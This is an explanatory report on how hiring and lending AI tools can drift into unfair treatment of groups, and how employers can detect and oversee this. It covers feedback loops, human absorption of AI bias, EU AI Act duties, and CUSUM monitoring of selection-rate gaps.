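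Group B gets 47 of the next 100 places. It then receives fewer contacts partly because fewer of its members are on the list, so it loses more places at the next retraining. Each retraining multiplies the ratio of group B's places to group A's by 0.9. After ten rounds, even though the recruiters' preferences haven't changed, group B has only 26 places, and recruiters contact about 15 people from group A and five from group B.

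The gap grows because the platform counts contacts without adjusting for how many people from each group the recruiters saw. If it used contact rates instead, group B would drop to 47 places and stay there. The recruiters' slight preference would still affect the list, but the effect would no longer compound. Real platforms rank individuals on many details, so we can't use this example to estimate how fast a real gap would grow. But it suggests that a monitor should check how the platform treats candidates whom no recruiter saw. If the training data record these candidates as rejected, the platform is learning from decisions that recruiters never made.

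Such a bias may be hard to recognise. Manish Raghavan, who teaches information technology at the MIT Sloan School of Management, warns in the Gulf News article that bias from employers' past recruiting can be entangled with statistical correlations.

People who get poor results from a system may also stop using it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulated a model that initially treated two equally large groups of users fairly. Users were more likely to leave if the model made mistakes about them, and each retraining minimised the average error among those who remained. As one group shrank, its errors counted for less in that average, so the model got better for the larger group and worse for the smaller one. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group was left in the data.

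Overall accuracy can improve while a system gets worse for one group, as *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out. Suppose a job site starts with 1,000 users in each of two groups and judges 85% of each group correctly. Later it has 1,000 users from group A, of whom it judges 92% correctly, and 100 from group B, of whom it judges 60% correctly. Its overall accuracy has risen from 85% to 89%, so someone monitoring only that figure would report progress.

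Researchers have rarely tested remedies over many rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over several rounds in a simulation or live trial. They note that researchers test most remedies only on a fixed dataset, which leaves the long-term effect on fairness unclear.

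### People who absorb the system's bias

An AI system's advice can change how people judge, and their judgements may then carry the system's bias back into its training data. Recruiters' choices would therefore be a better check on a hiring tool if the recruiters judged candidates independently of it. The same is true of case reviewers' overrides when an employer uses them to retrain the tool.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested most of this cycle in experiments with 1,401 people. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of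 new sets as more sad.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label. Recruiters' clicks are probably noisy too, so a hiring model might exaggerate a slight preference among recruiters in the same way, although these experiments didn't test that.

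Next, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the biased network. In each trial with the network, they gave their own answer before they saw the network's, so they couldn't copy it. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, they first answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations, and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no significant change. The difference arose partly because those answers were less biased than the network's, and partly because people picked up more bias from a source if they believed it was an AI.

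Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the changed answers, so they demonstrated the steps of the loop but did not show that the bias keeps growing with each round.

In another of their experiments, which more closely resembled hiring, participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Before seeing the pictures, these participants chose white men 32.4% of the time, and afterwards 38.2%. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

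People may not notice that a biased algorithm is influencing them. In a third experiment, 120 people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by about 25 percentage points shifted their own estimates upwards by about two points. Relative to where participants had started, an accurate algorithm improved their estimates as much as the biased one distorted them, yet they thought the biased one had influenced them less. An employer therefore can't rely on asking its reviewers whether the tool has affected their judgement.

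The effect can also continue after the advice stops. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of cells in two colours by judging which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 pictures and wrong advice on the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI got an average of 2.2 of these ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

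Later experiments added a second phase without advice. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with medical students. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the type of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Participants | With the AI's advice | After the advice stopped | Comparison group without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
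| 199 people online (2023) | 35% | 18% | 6% in the first phase, 5% in the second |
| 197 people online (2023) | 37% | 33% | 7% in the first phase; this group then got the AI's advice |
| 86 medical students (2025) | 35% | 26% | 1% in both phases |

After the advice stopped, the difference between the two groups of medical students was large (Cohen's h of 0.88, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large). The bias also spread to pictures the AI had never advised on. When the two colours were equally common and there was no right answer, students who had used the AI chose its mistaken diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 39% in the other group. Good advice also had a lasting but much smaller effect. On the remaining pictures, Vicente and colleagues found that students who had used the AI made almost no errors, compared with about 2% in the other group.

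Practising without the AI and noticing its errors gave participants little protection against its bad advice. In the experiment with 197 people, the comparison group worked alone first and made few mistakes, but its error rate rose to 37% once it got the AI's advice. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed errors in that advice. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduce the effect but don't remove it.

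These experiments do not show that a recruiter would retain a hiring tool's bias for months, because the phase without advice came straight after the phase with it. Glickman and Sharot say that how long such effects last remains an open question. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, said that the 2023 study involved no trained medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software. The later study used medical students, but the disease and the AI were still invented.

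The AI's bias was also fixed from the start, whereas a tool that drifts may give good advice for months before it goes wrong, which could make its later errors harder to resist. In the experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's help made more mistakes on the last five bad recommendations than on the first five. Vicente and Matute think either fatigue or growing trust could explain this.

### Evidence from working systems

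Researchers have proved that these loops can occur and have produced them in simulations, but they are hard to identify in a working system because an unfair result looks much the same whether it comes from the original data, a change in applicants or retraining. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that LinkedIn found a bias in its job-matching system and built a second AI program to counteract it. This discovery does not show that feedback from users caused the bias.

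Other cases are just as hard to interpret, including the reversal in Hispanic applicants' approval rates at Upstart. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a Danish recruitment platform where the gender balance of the recommendations changed over 27 months, even though nobody retrained the model during that time.

The clearest observation of advice changing someone's judgement at work comes from one person, Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids). She reads kidney ultrasounds and helped oversee a model that predicts how serious a blockage is. The model was on silent trial, meaning researchers recorded its predictions but didn't use them in patients' care. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that Rickard nevertheless learned to anticipate the model's predictions. Over three years, the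 share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

The hospital regards this as an improvement and says that nothing else in Rickard's practice had changed. But Rickard is one person and there was no comparison group, so three more years of experience might have had the same effect. If the model did change her judgement, her agreement with it is weaker evidence that the model is right. The same would be true if an employer checked a hiring tool against the choices of a recruiter who had used it for three years.

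## Assigning overseers, data and authority before launch

The weeks before launch are an employer's last chance to see how its recruiters judge applicants without the tool's influence. Other evidence is just as hard to recover later, so the organisation has to decide in advance what to record, who may see the records and who can stop the system.

### The baseline record

A baseline is a written description of how the system treats each group at launch. It should give the number of applicants, recommendations and final decisions in each group, along with the margin of error. Without a baseline, an overseer who finds in December that the tool selects 24% of group B can't tell whether the rate has fallen or was always that low.

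Selection rates show that something has changed, but to work out what, the organisation also needs a record of the applicants' details in each group. A lender also needs to record how often the model approves good and bad payers. Without those approval figures from launch, the lender in the earlier example couldn't have estimated how far group B's repayment rate had fallen.

If the organisation plans to retrain the tool, it should keep a working copy of the original. Suppose the retrained tool selects 24% of group B. The employer can run the original on the same month's applicants. If the original would also have selected 24%, the applicants have changed. If it would have selected 30%, the retraining caused the fall.

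Recruiters can contribute to the baseline by judging a sample of applications before they see any scores, and then judging a similar sample a year later. Experience also changes people's judgement, so the comparison works better if a few recruiters keep working without the tool.

Finally, the baseline should state which fairness measure takes priority and how far it may move before someone has to investigate. An organisation that leaves these decisions until a gap appears will be tempted to pick whichever measure makes the system look best. For example, when the approval rate for group B fell, the lender could have answered critics by pointing to calibration instead.

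If the employer used the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor applied to approval rates, it would start investigating once group B's selection rate dropped below 27%, before the rate reached 24%. It would also need a rule for telling a real fall from normal monthly variation. A drop below the threshold should only start an investigation, because a lower selection rate doesn't by itself show that the tool has got worse.

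### A log of recommendations and overrides

The employer also needs a log that records the tool's recommendations separately from the reviewers' decisions. Suppose the tool recommends 240 people from group A (30%) and 48 from group B (24%). The reviewers accept every recommendation for group A, but in group B they reject eight of the 48 and add two people the tool had rejected. The employer then selects 42 people from group B, or 21%. Six points of the resulting nine-point gap come from the tool and three from the reviewers.

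Overrides can also hide a problem. If the reviewers had accepted all 48 and added another 12 people from group B, the employer would have selected 60, as it did at launch. A system monitor who saw only the final decisions could not have told that the tool had changed.

Each entry should show which version of the model made the recommendation, the reason for any override, and when the reviewer opened and closed the file. The times could matter in a legal dispute about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision will rarely prove this bias, and suggest that expert witnesses could check the time stamps for signs of inattention. For example, it would be hard to argue that a reviewer who closed 100 files in 20 minutes had examined each one carefully.

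The log also has to last long enough to be useful. The EU AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an employer may need a year to judge how a new recruit is doing, and borrowers can default long after that.

### Access to data about groups

These comparisons require knowing, at least roughly, which group each applicant belongs to. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but the AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception previously covered only the companies that develop high-risk systems, which the Act calls providers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and extended the exception to the organisations that use those systems, which the Act calls deployers.

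The new Article 4a mentions in particular the risk of bias from feedback loops. But it gives deployers permission to look for bias without obliging them to, and it sets strict conditions:

- The organisation can't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
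- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The deletion rule makes it harder to monitor fairness drift, which requires comparing this year with last year. An employer can work around this by saving monthly totals for each group, which normally identify nobody, before deleting the individual records. The ban on passing data to others seems to stop an employer from sending applicants' ethnic origin to the company that made the tool, though it could still send totals.

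Some comparisons do not need the exception. The list of sensitive data reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules on personal data.

In the United States, employers and lenders face different rules on collecting data about race and sex. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule also call for employers to keep records of how their selection methods affect applicants by sex, race and ethnic group. If the agencies rescind the guidelines, that provision will disappear along with the threshold. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, has long barred lenders from asking most applicants about race or sex, except on home loans. People who test other loans for racial bias therefore usually estimate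 each borrower's race from surname and address.

Estimating people's group membership tends to make a gap in selection rates look smaller than it is. Suppose the employer's estimates are correct for 760 of the 800 people in group A and 160 of the 200 in group B. The tool's true selection rates are 30% for group A and 24% for group B.

| | Labelled group A | Labelled group B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in group A | 760 | 40 |
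| Really in group B | 40 | 160 |
| Expected selections | 237.6 | 50.4 |
| Apparent selection rate | 29.7% | 25.2% |

The apparent gap is 4.5 percentage points instead of six, and the ratio is 0.85 instead of 0.80. This assumes that the tool treats mislabelled people like everyone else in their true group. If it favours members of group B whose names and addresses resemble group A's, the estimate could exaggerate the gap instead. An employer that relies on estimates should use the same method at launch and afterwards, because switching methods could change the figures even when the actual gap has stayed the same. In Europe, an estimate of someone's ethnic origin probably counts as sensitive data too, so estimating may not avoid the legal conditions.

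### Three overseers in a hiring case

Data and logs are of little use unless specific people have the job of reading them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for dividing this work, based on a seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which means an organisation has to assign it to someone and train that person for it.

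Their hiring example is a system that scores recorded job interviews. Applicants film themselves answering questions. One part of the system transcribes their answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. Poor sound is known to cause transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score and are worse for people whose first language isn't English.

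Gaube and colleagues assign three people to oversee it.

| | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Each applicant's video and score, with warnings about poor sound and transcription errors | A dashboard of technical benchmarks and fairness measures, including changes in the scores of different groups | Problems that the other two report |
| What they must know | How to judge an applicant's fit and how to use the score | How to assess technical benchmarks | How to assess fairness problems in AI |
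| What they may do | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently | Warn the other two, or stop the scoring | Warn the other two, stop the scoring, or suggest a remedy |

The hiring manager is a case reviewer, and the technician is a system monitor. The compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a fairness problem, which neither of the others is trained to judge.

This arrangement gives two people a chance to catch errors from the system's known weakness, which show up both in individual cases and in the totals. Suppose the employer starts advertising abroad, and more applicants speak English as a second language. The hiring manager gets a warning about transcription errors in one applicant's interview and sets the score aside. If the system records who belongs to this group, the technician sees that the group's scores have fallen and tells the compliance officer.

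The fall from 30% to 24% in the running example would be harder to catch. No warning would appear on any single file, so catching it would depend on the technician. If the technician saw the change but took it for a harmless shift in who was applying, the compliance officer might never hear of it, because the officer sees only what the others report. Sending the group totals directly to the officer as well would let the officer see the fall without relying on the technician to report it.

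The example is also vague about who has to act. Both the technician and the compliance officer may stop the scoring, but the instructions leave the decision to each person's training and discretion. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that they found a risk, when writing out the roles and thresholds for this case, that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An employer could reduce that risk by naming one person who must decide within, say, five working days of a breach of the tolerance, and a deputy to cover absences.

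The hiring manager in the example has a different difficulty, because checking doubtful scores by hand takes time and the manager answers to a group leader for filling posts successfully and quickly. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI recommendations quickly, and that organisations may blame individual overseers for failures that began with the system's designers or managers.

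Authority to stop a system is also of little use unless the work can be done another way. If a recruiter needs 15 minutes to assess an application unaided, 1,000 applications a month take 250 hours, or 25 hours for each of ten recruiters. A monitor who knows they don't have that time will hesitate to stop the tool over an uncertain measure of bias. Options that need less manual work are to return to an earlier version of the model, if the problem began with retraining, or to suspend the tool for one type of job. The employer should test its chosen option before launch.

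The framework is a planning aid, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces bias. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template by filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed unclear responsibilities, but they didn't measure whether overseers organised this way catch more problems.

### Who decides what would have been fair

The compliance officer has to decide whether a difference is unfair, and the provider and the deployer may disagree about this. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a tool that selects people to interview. The provider has said that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's, and that it expects the tool to meet this standard. An employer then finds that the tool has selected 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's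 standard.

The employer may reasonably disagree, because the groups in Laux and Ruschemeier's example are small. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Even a tool that gave all 20 candidates the same 35% chance of selection would select women at less than 80% of the men's rate about 36% of the time.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the employer's overseer isn't bound by the provider's figure. Under the AI Act, oversight should protect fundamental rights, so the overseer has to consider EU discrimination law, which has no fixed threshold. Courts have relied less on statistics than on the context of each case and judges' intuition. Failing the provider's test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an employer has broken the law, and passing it presumably doesn't rule that out.

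The provider and the employer each have some claim to decide. The provider knows how the system works, and it sets its figure in advance, so anyone can check it. But it also has a strong incentive to choose a figure that its product will meet. The employer knows the job, has the applications, and may have to defend its decisions in court. But it also has an interest in explaining away a gap that would be expensive to fix.

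Drift makes the employer's knowledge more important, because the provider's ratio can't show whether a new gap comes from the tool or from a change in who applies. Someone has to read the rejected applications to find out. A sensible division is for the provider's ratio to trigger a review, and for the employer to assess the gap under discrimination law and record its reasons. If the contract sets out this division, the provider and employer won't have to argue about it when a gap appears.

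The disagreement also makes it hard to hold overseers accountable. To show that an overseer gave in to automation bias, a court would need some idea of what an unbiased person would have decided. If the employer's overseer accepts a ratio of 0.75, that could be careless trust in the tool or a sound judgement about a small sample.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act treats many uses of AI in employment and credit assessment as high-risk, and most of its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them.

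| Subject | Who is responsible | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Limiting feedback loops in systems that keep learning (Article 15) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Appointing capable overseers with enough authority (Article 26) | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring the system after sale (Article 72) | Provider | In practice, from 2 December 2027 |
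| Helping staff to understand AI (Article 4) | Both | Now |
| Permission to use sensitive data to find bias (Article 4a) | Both | Now |

Under Article 14, a provider must design its system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also requires the deployer to monitor the system and, if the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

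Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in how the Act divides these duties. The Act mentions automation bias only among the duties of the provider, which controls the screen and instructions that overseers use. But psychologists also trace automation bias to workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers as including a duty to make them aware of the bias. They also argue that a provider can't comply just by notifying people that automation bias exists, because the Act requires effective oversight.

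The duty on staff knowledge that already applies is weaker. Since the July amendment, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but it explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. An employer could probably comply by giving overseers a short course that leaves them unable to interpret a fairness dashboard.

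Article 15 addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Providers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule clearly covers a hiring platform that constantly learns from recruiters' clicks. It's less clear whether it covers a credit model that its provider replaces every few months with a version trained on recent loans, although the same loop can arise. Article 26, as given in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires deployers to make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control those data. A lender that begins advertising to a new kind of customer might have to check whether its input data still meet that standard.

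Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, a page in its online guide to the Act, explains that this helps providers deal promptly with risks from systems that keep learning. The amendment didn't postpone Article 72, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining which hiring and credit systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

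A provider can compare results across many customers, which may reveal a small drift that no single employer has enough applicants to detect. But the provider depends on those employers for data, and Article 4a seems to stop them from sharing individual applicants' ethnic origin, so a provider that wants to monitor racial gaps will need to ask for group totals, preferably in the original contract.

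Organisations that want to prepare early have little official guidance. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which would leave providers three months to use it.

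The amended Act also leaves out many systems already in use. If a private employer's hiring tool goes into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A fixed model launched in November 2027 could therefore drift for years without coming under these duties. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change. The employer would still have to obey discrimination law, but the AI Act wouldn't require it to appoint anyone to oversee the tool.

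## Detecting a growing gap in the outcome figures

Once the tool is in use, the system monitor relies mainly on four numbers each month: how many people applied from each of two groups, and how many from each group the tool recommended. Suppose the tool recommended 30% of each group at launch, but one month it recommends 240 of 800 applicants from group A (30%) and 48 of 200 from group B (24%). The tool may have started to treat group B differently, or the drop may be due to chance.

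### Telling a gap from chance

A significance test compares the gap with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same true rate. For one month's figures, the calculation is:

- Selection rate of both groups together: 288 ÷ 1,000 = 0.288
- Standard error: √(0.288 × 0.712 × (1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.0358, or 3.6 percentage points
- Test statistic: 0.06 ÷ 0.0358 = 1.7

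By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the statistic is at least 1.96 above or below zero, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. One month's figures don't reach that threshold. This much noise is normal for samples of this size. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) measured gaps between groups in ten batches of 1,000 records from a US census dataset, and the confidence intervals were 7 to 11 points wide.

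If the same monthly figures recur for three months in a row, the totals are 720 of 2,400 for group A and 144 of 600 for group B. The gap is still six points, but the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the statistic is 2.9. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries.

Real counts won't be exactly 48 every month. If the tool's true rates are now 30% and 24%, one month's figures will reach the significance threshold of 1.96 only about 38% of the time. Pooling two months raises that to about 67%, and pooling three raises it to about 84%. A monitor who takes one month without a significant result as proof that nothing has changed will therefore miss this gap about six times in ten.

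Testing every month until a result is significant makes a false alarm more likely than testing once. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Statisticians have designed tests for repeated checking. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) describes one that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level across all the checks combined. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, present programs that update their estimate of a system's bias after every decision. Some of these have a margin of error that holds at all times at once, and others have a weaker one that holds only at each time separately. A monitor who plans to act on the first worrying figure needs a margin that holds at all times at once.

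But pooling can hide a recent change, because the monitor doesn't know when the change began and may include months from before it. Suppose the tool became unfair at the start of October. The total for the year then combines nine fair months with three unfair ones, so Group B's rate is 28.5%, the gap is only 1.5 points, and the statistic is 1.4. The last three months alone would have given a statistic of 2.9.

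### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this problem by adding up evidence and discarding old months in which nothing was wrong. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use charts of this type to catch small, lasting changes in a process. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula. Applied to a selection-rate gap, it is:

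new total = old total + this month's gap − expected gap − slack

If the result is negative, the monitor sets the total to zero. The expected gap comes from the baseline and is zero in the running example. The slack pulls the total back towards zero in ordinary months. The best slack for catching a change of a given size is half that size, so a monitor who wants to catch a six-point gap uses three points. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, which here is ten points.

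The table covers six months. The tool selects 30% of group A every month and changes how it treats group B at the start of month 3. All figures except the counts are in percentage points.

| Month | Group B selected, out of 200 | Gap | Gap minus slack | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 51 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
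| 5 | 47 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 47 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 (alarm) |

No single month in the table has a significant gap, but the total passes the limit in the fourth month after the change. Bourazas also uses the chart to estimate when the change began, taking the first month after the total was last at zero, which here is month 3. The monitor can then check what else happened that month, such as a retraining or a new advertising campaign.

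How long an alarm takes on average, and how often a false one comes, follow from an approximation by the statistician Siegmund, which Bourazas also gives. The first step is to express the slack and the limit in standard errors. If both groups' true rates are 30%, one month's standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 × (1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.0362. The slack is then k = 0.03 ÷ 0.0362 = 0.828, and the limit is h = 0.10 ÷ 0.0362 = 2.76. The average number of months until an alarm is:

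(eˣ − x − 1) ÷ 2k², where x = 2k(h + 1.166)

With no real gap, x is 6.503 and eˣ is about 667, so the average is (667 − 6.5 − 1) ÷ 1.371, or about 480 months. With a true gap of six points, the total tends to rise by three points a month instead of falling by three, so k becomes −0.828 and x becomes −6.503. The average is then (0.0015 + 6.503 − 1) ÷ 1.371, or 4.0 months.

A company that sells the tool to 100 employers of this size might keep a chart for each. If each chart gives a false alarm every 40 years on average, and the charts are independent, the company will get a false alarm every 4.8 months on average. The table compares several rules and includes only alarms about gaps that disadvantage group B.

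| Rule | Average time to notice a six-point gap | Average time between false alarms on one chart | The same with 100 independent charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test every month | 2.6 months | 40 months | 12 days |
| CUSUM, limit of 5 points | 2.4 months | 46 months | 2 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit of 10 points | 4.0 months | 480 months | 5 months |
| CUSUM, limit of 15 points | 5.7 months | 4,800 months | 4 years |

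Raising the limit from five points to ten delays detection by about a month and a half and makes false alarms ten times rarer. In the running example, the tool passes over roughly 20 more people from group B during that delay whom it would have selected at launch. Whether the longer delay is acceptable depends on how many charts someone has to read. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, lists alert fatigue among the main problems that practitioners report. A monitor who has investigated ten false alarms may not examine the next alarm closely, so an organisation has to test the monitor's response as well as the chart.

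The chart is slower when a gap grows gradually. If the gap widens by half a point a month, the total tends to stay low for the first six months because the gap is still within the slack. Without chance variation, the alarm would come in month 12, when the gap reaches six points. The chart would take about three years on average to detect a lasting gap of two points, which is always within the slack. With a smaller slack, it would catch both gaps sooner but would need a higher limit to keep false alarms rare.

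### Where the chart goes wrong

The figure of 480 months between false alarms depends on an accurate baseline. Suppose the employer sets the expected gap from a single month in which group B happens to do three points better than group A. If the two groups are treated equally, chance alone would give group B a lead that large about one month in five. In every later month, a true gap of zero would then count as three points worse than expected. That equals the slack, so the total no longer tends to fall back, and false alarms come about every 15 months. An average over the first year would be a safer baseline, since its standard error is only about one point.

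For a small employer with 80 applicants a month from group A and 20 from group B, the standard error is more than three times as large. The same slack and limit would produce a false alarm about every six months. To return to one false alarm every 480 months, the monitor would have to raise the limit to 80 points, and the chart would then take about two years to detect a six-point gap. Small employers therefore have a strong reason to pool their totals through the tool's provider.

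Siegmund's formula also assumes that each month's random variation is independent of the previous month's. If a graduate recruitment season brings in different applicants for several months, bad months will cluster. Bourazas gives an example in which a chart designed to produce a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38, because each observation partly depends on the one before. The usual remedy is to predict the regular pattern first, for example from the same months in earlier years, and then chart only the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

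The evidence for using these charts on fairness gaps comes mostly from simulations. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested the method on computer-generated patients. They simulated 16 diseases with three random groups of patients each, for a total of 48 runs. In each run, the chart followed the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Each observation covered 1,200 patients. From the 20th observation on, the researchers made the model miss more and more of the true cases among the uninsured and Medicaid patients.

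| Alarm limit | Changes caught, out of 48 | Average delay when caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 1.5 observations | 59 |
| Medium | 40 | 2.5 observations | 27 |
| High | 38 | 2.9 observations | 11 |

With the medium limit, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random groups of patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues had set each run's limit from the variation in its first eight observations. The group with the noisiest start therefore had the highest limits, so the chart missed changes there. An organisation that copies its limit from another employer or a different period could get many false alarms or many misses without knowing which.

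An employer charting selection rates is in a somewhat better position, because it can calculate the standard error from the number of applicants instead of estimating it from a few months of data. But real hiring data could vary more than the formula predicts, and published tests on real drift are scarce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) also tested the chart only on simulated drift.

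### Which jobs and groups to separate

A single total for each group can hide gaps that go in opposite directions. Suppose the employer uses the tool for two jobs, and each attracts 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. For warehouse work, the tool selects 30% of group A and 42% of group B. For finance, it selects 30% of group A and 18% of group B. Overall it selects 30% of each group, so a chart of the totals would stay flat even though the selection-rate ratio in finance is 0.60.

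Averaging hid gaps of this kind in the largest public study of real hiring recommendations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company that builds screening algorithms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees in the role had played. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. Some models served more than one position.

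Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similarly reassuring totals.

Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

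| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| The same, corrected for the number of tests | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (corrected) | 25.9% | 14.7% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so the correction limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged positions to 5%. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to an employer, since a regulator might investigate any position that looks bad. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group in the positions still flagged after correction, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Grouping the positions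 by type of occupation hid nearly all of this disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the result with an example much like the warehouse and finance jobs above.

The study has limits that also apply to most monitors. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers didn't know who was qualified or whom the employers finally hired. They also combined four years of data for each position, so they found hidden gaps but can't tell whether any grew. Some may have grown, because pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that seven models had been trained under that constraint. But the study doesn't compare the models' results at launch with their later results.

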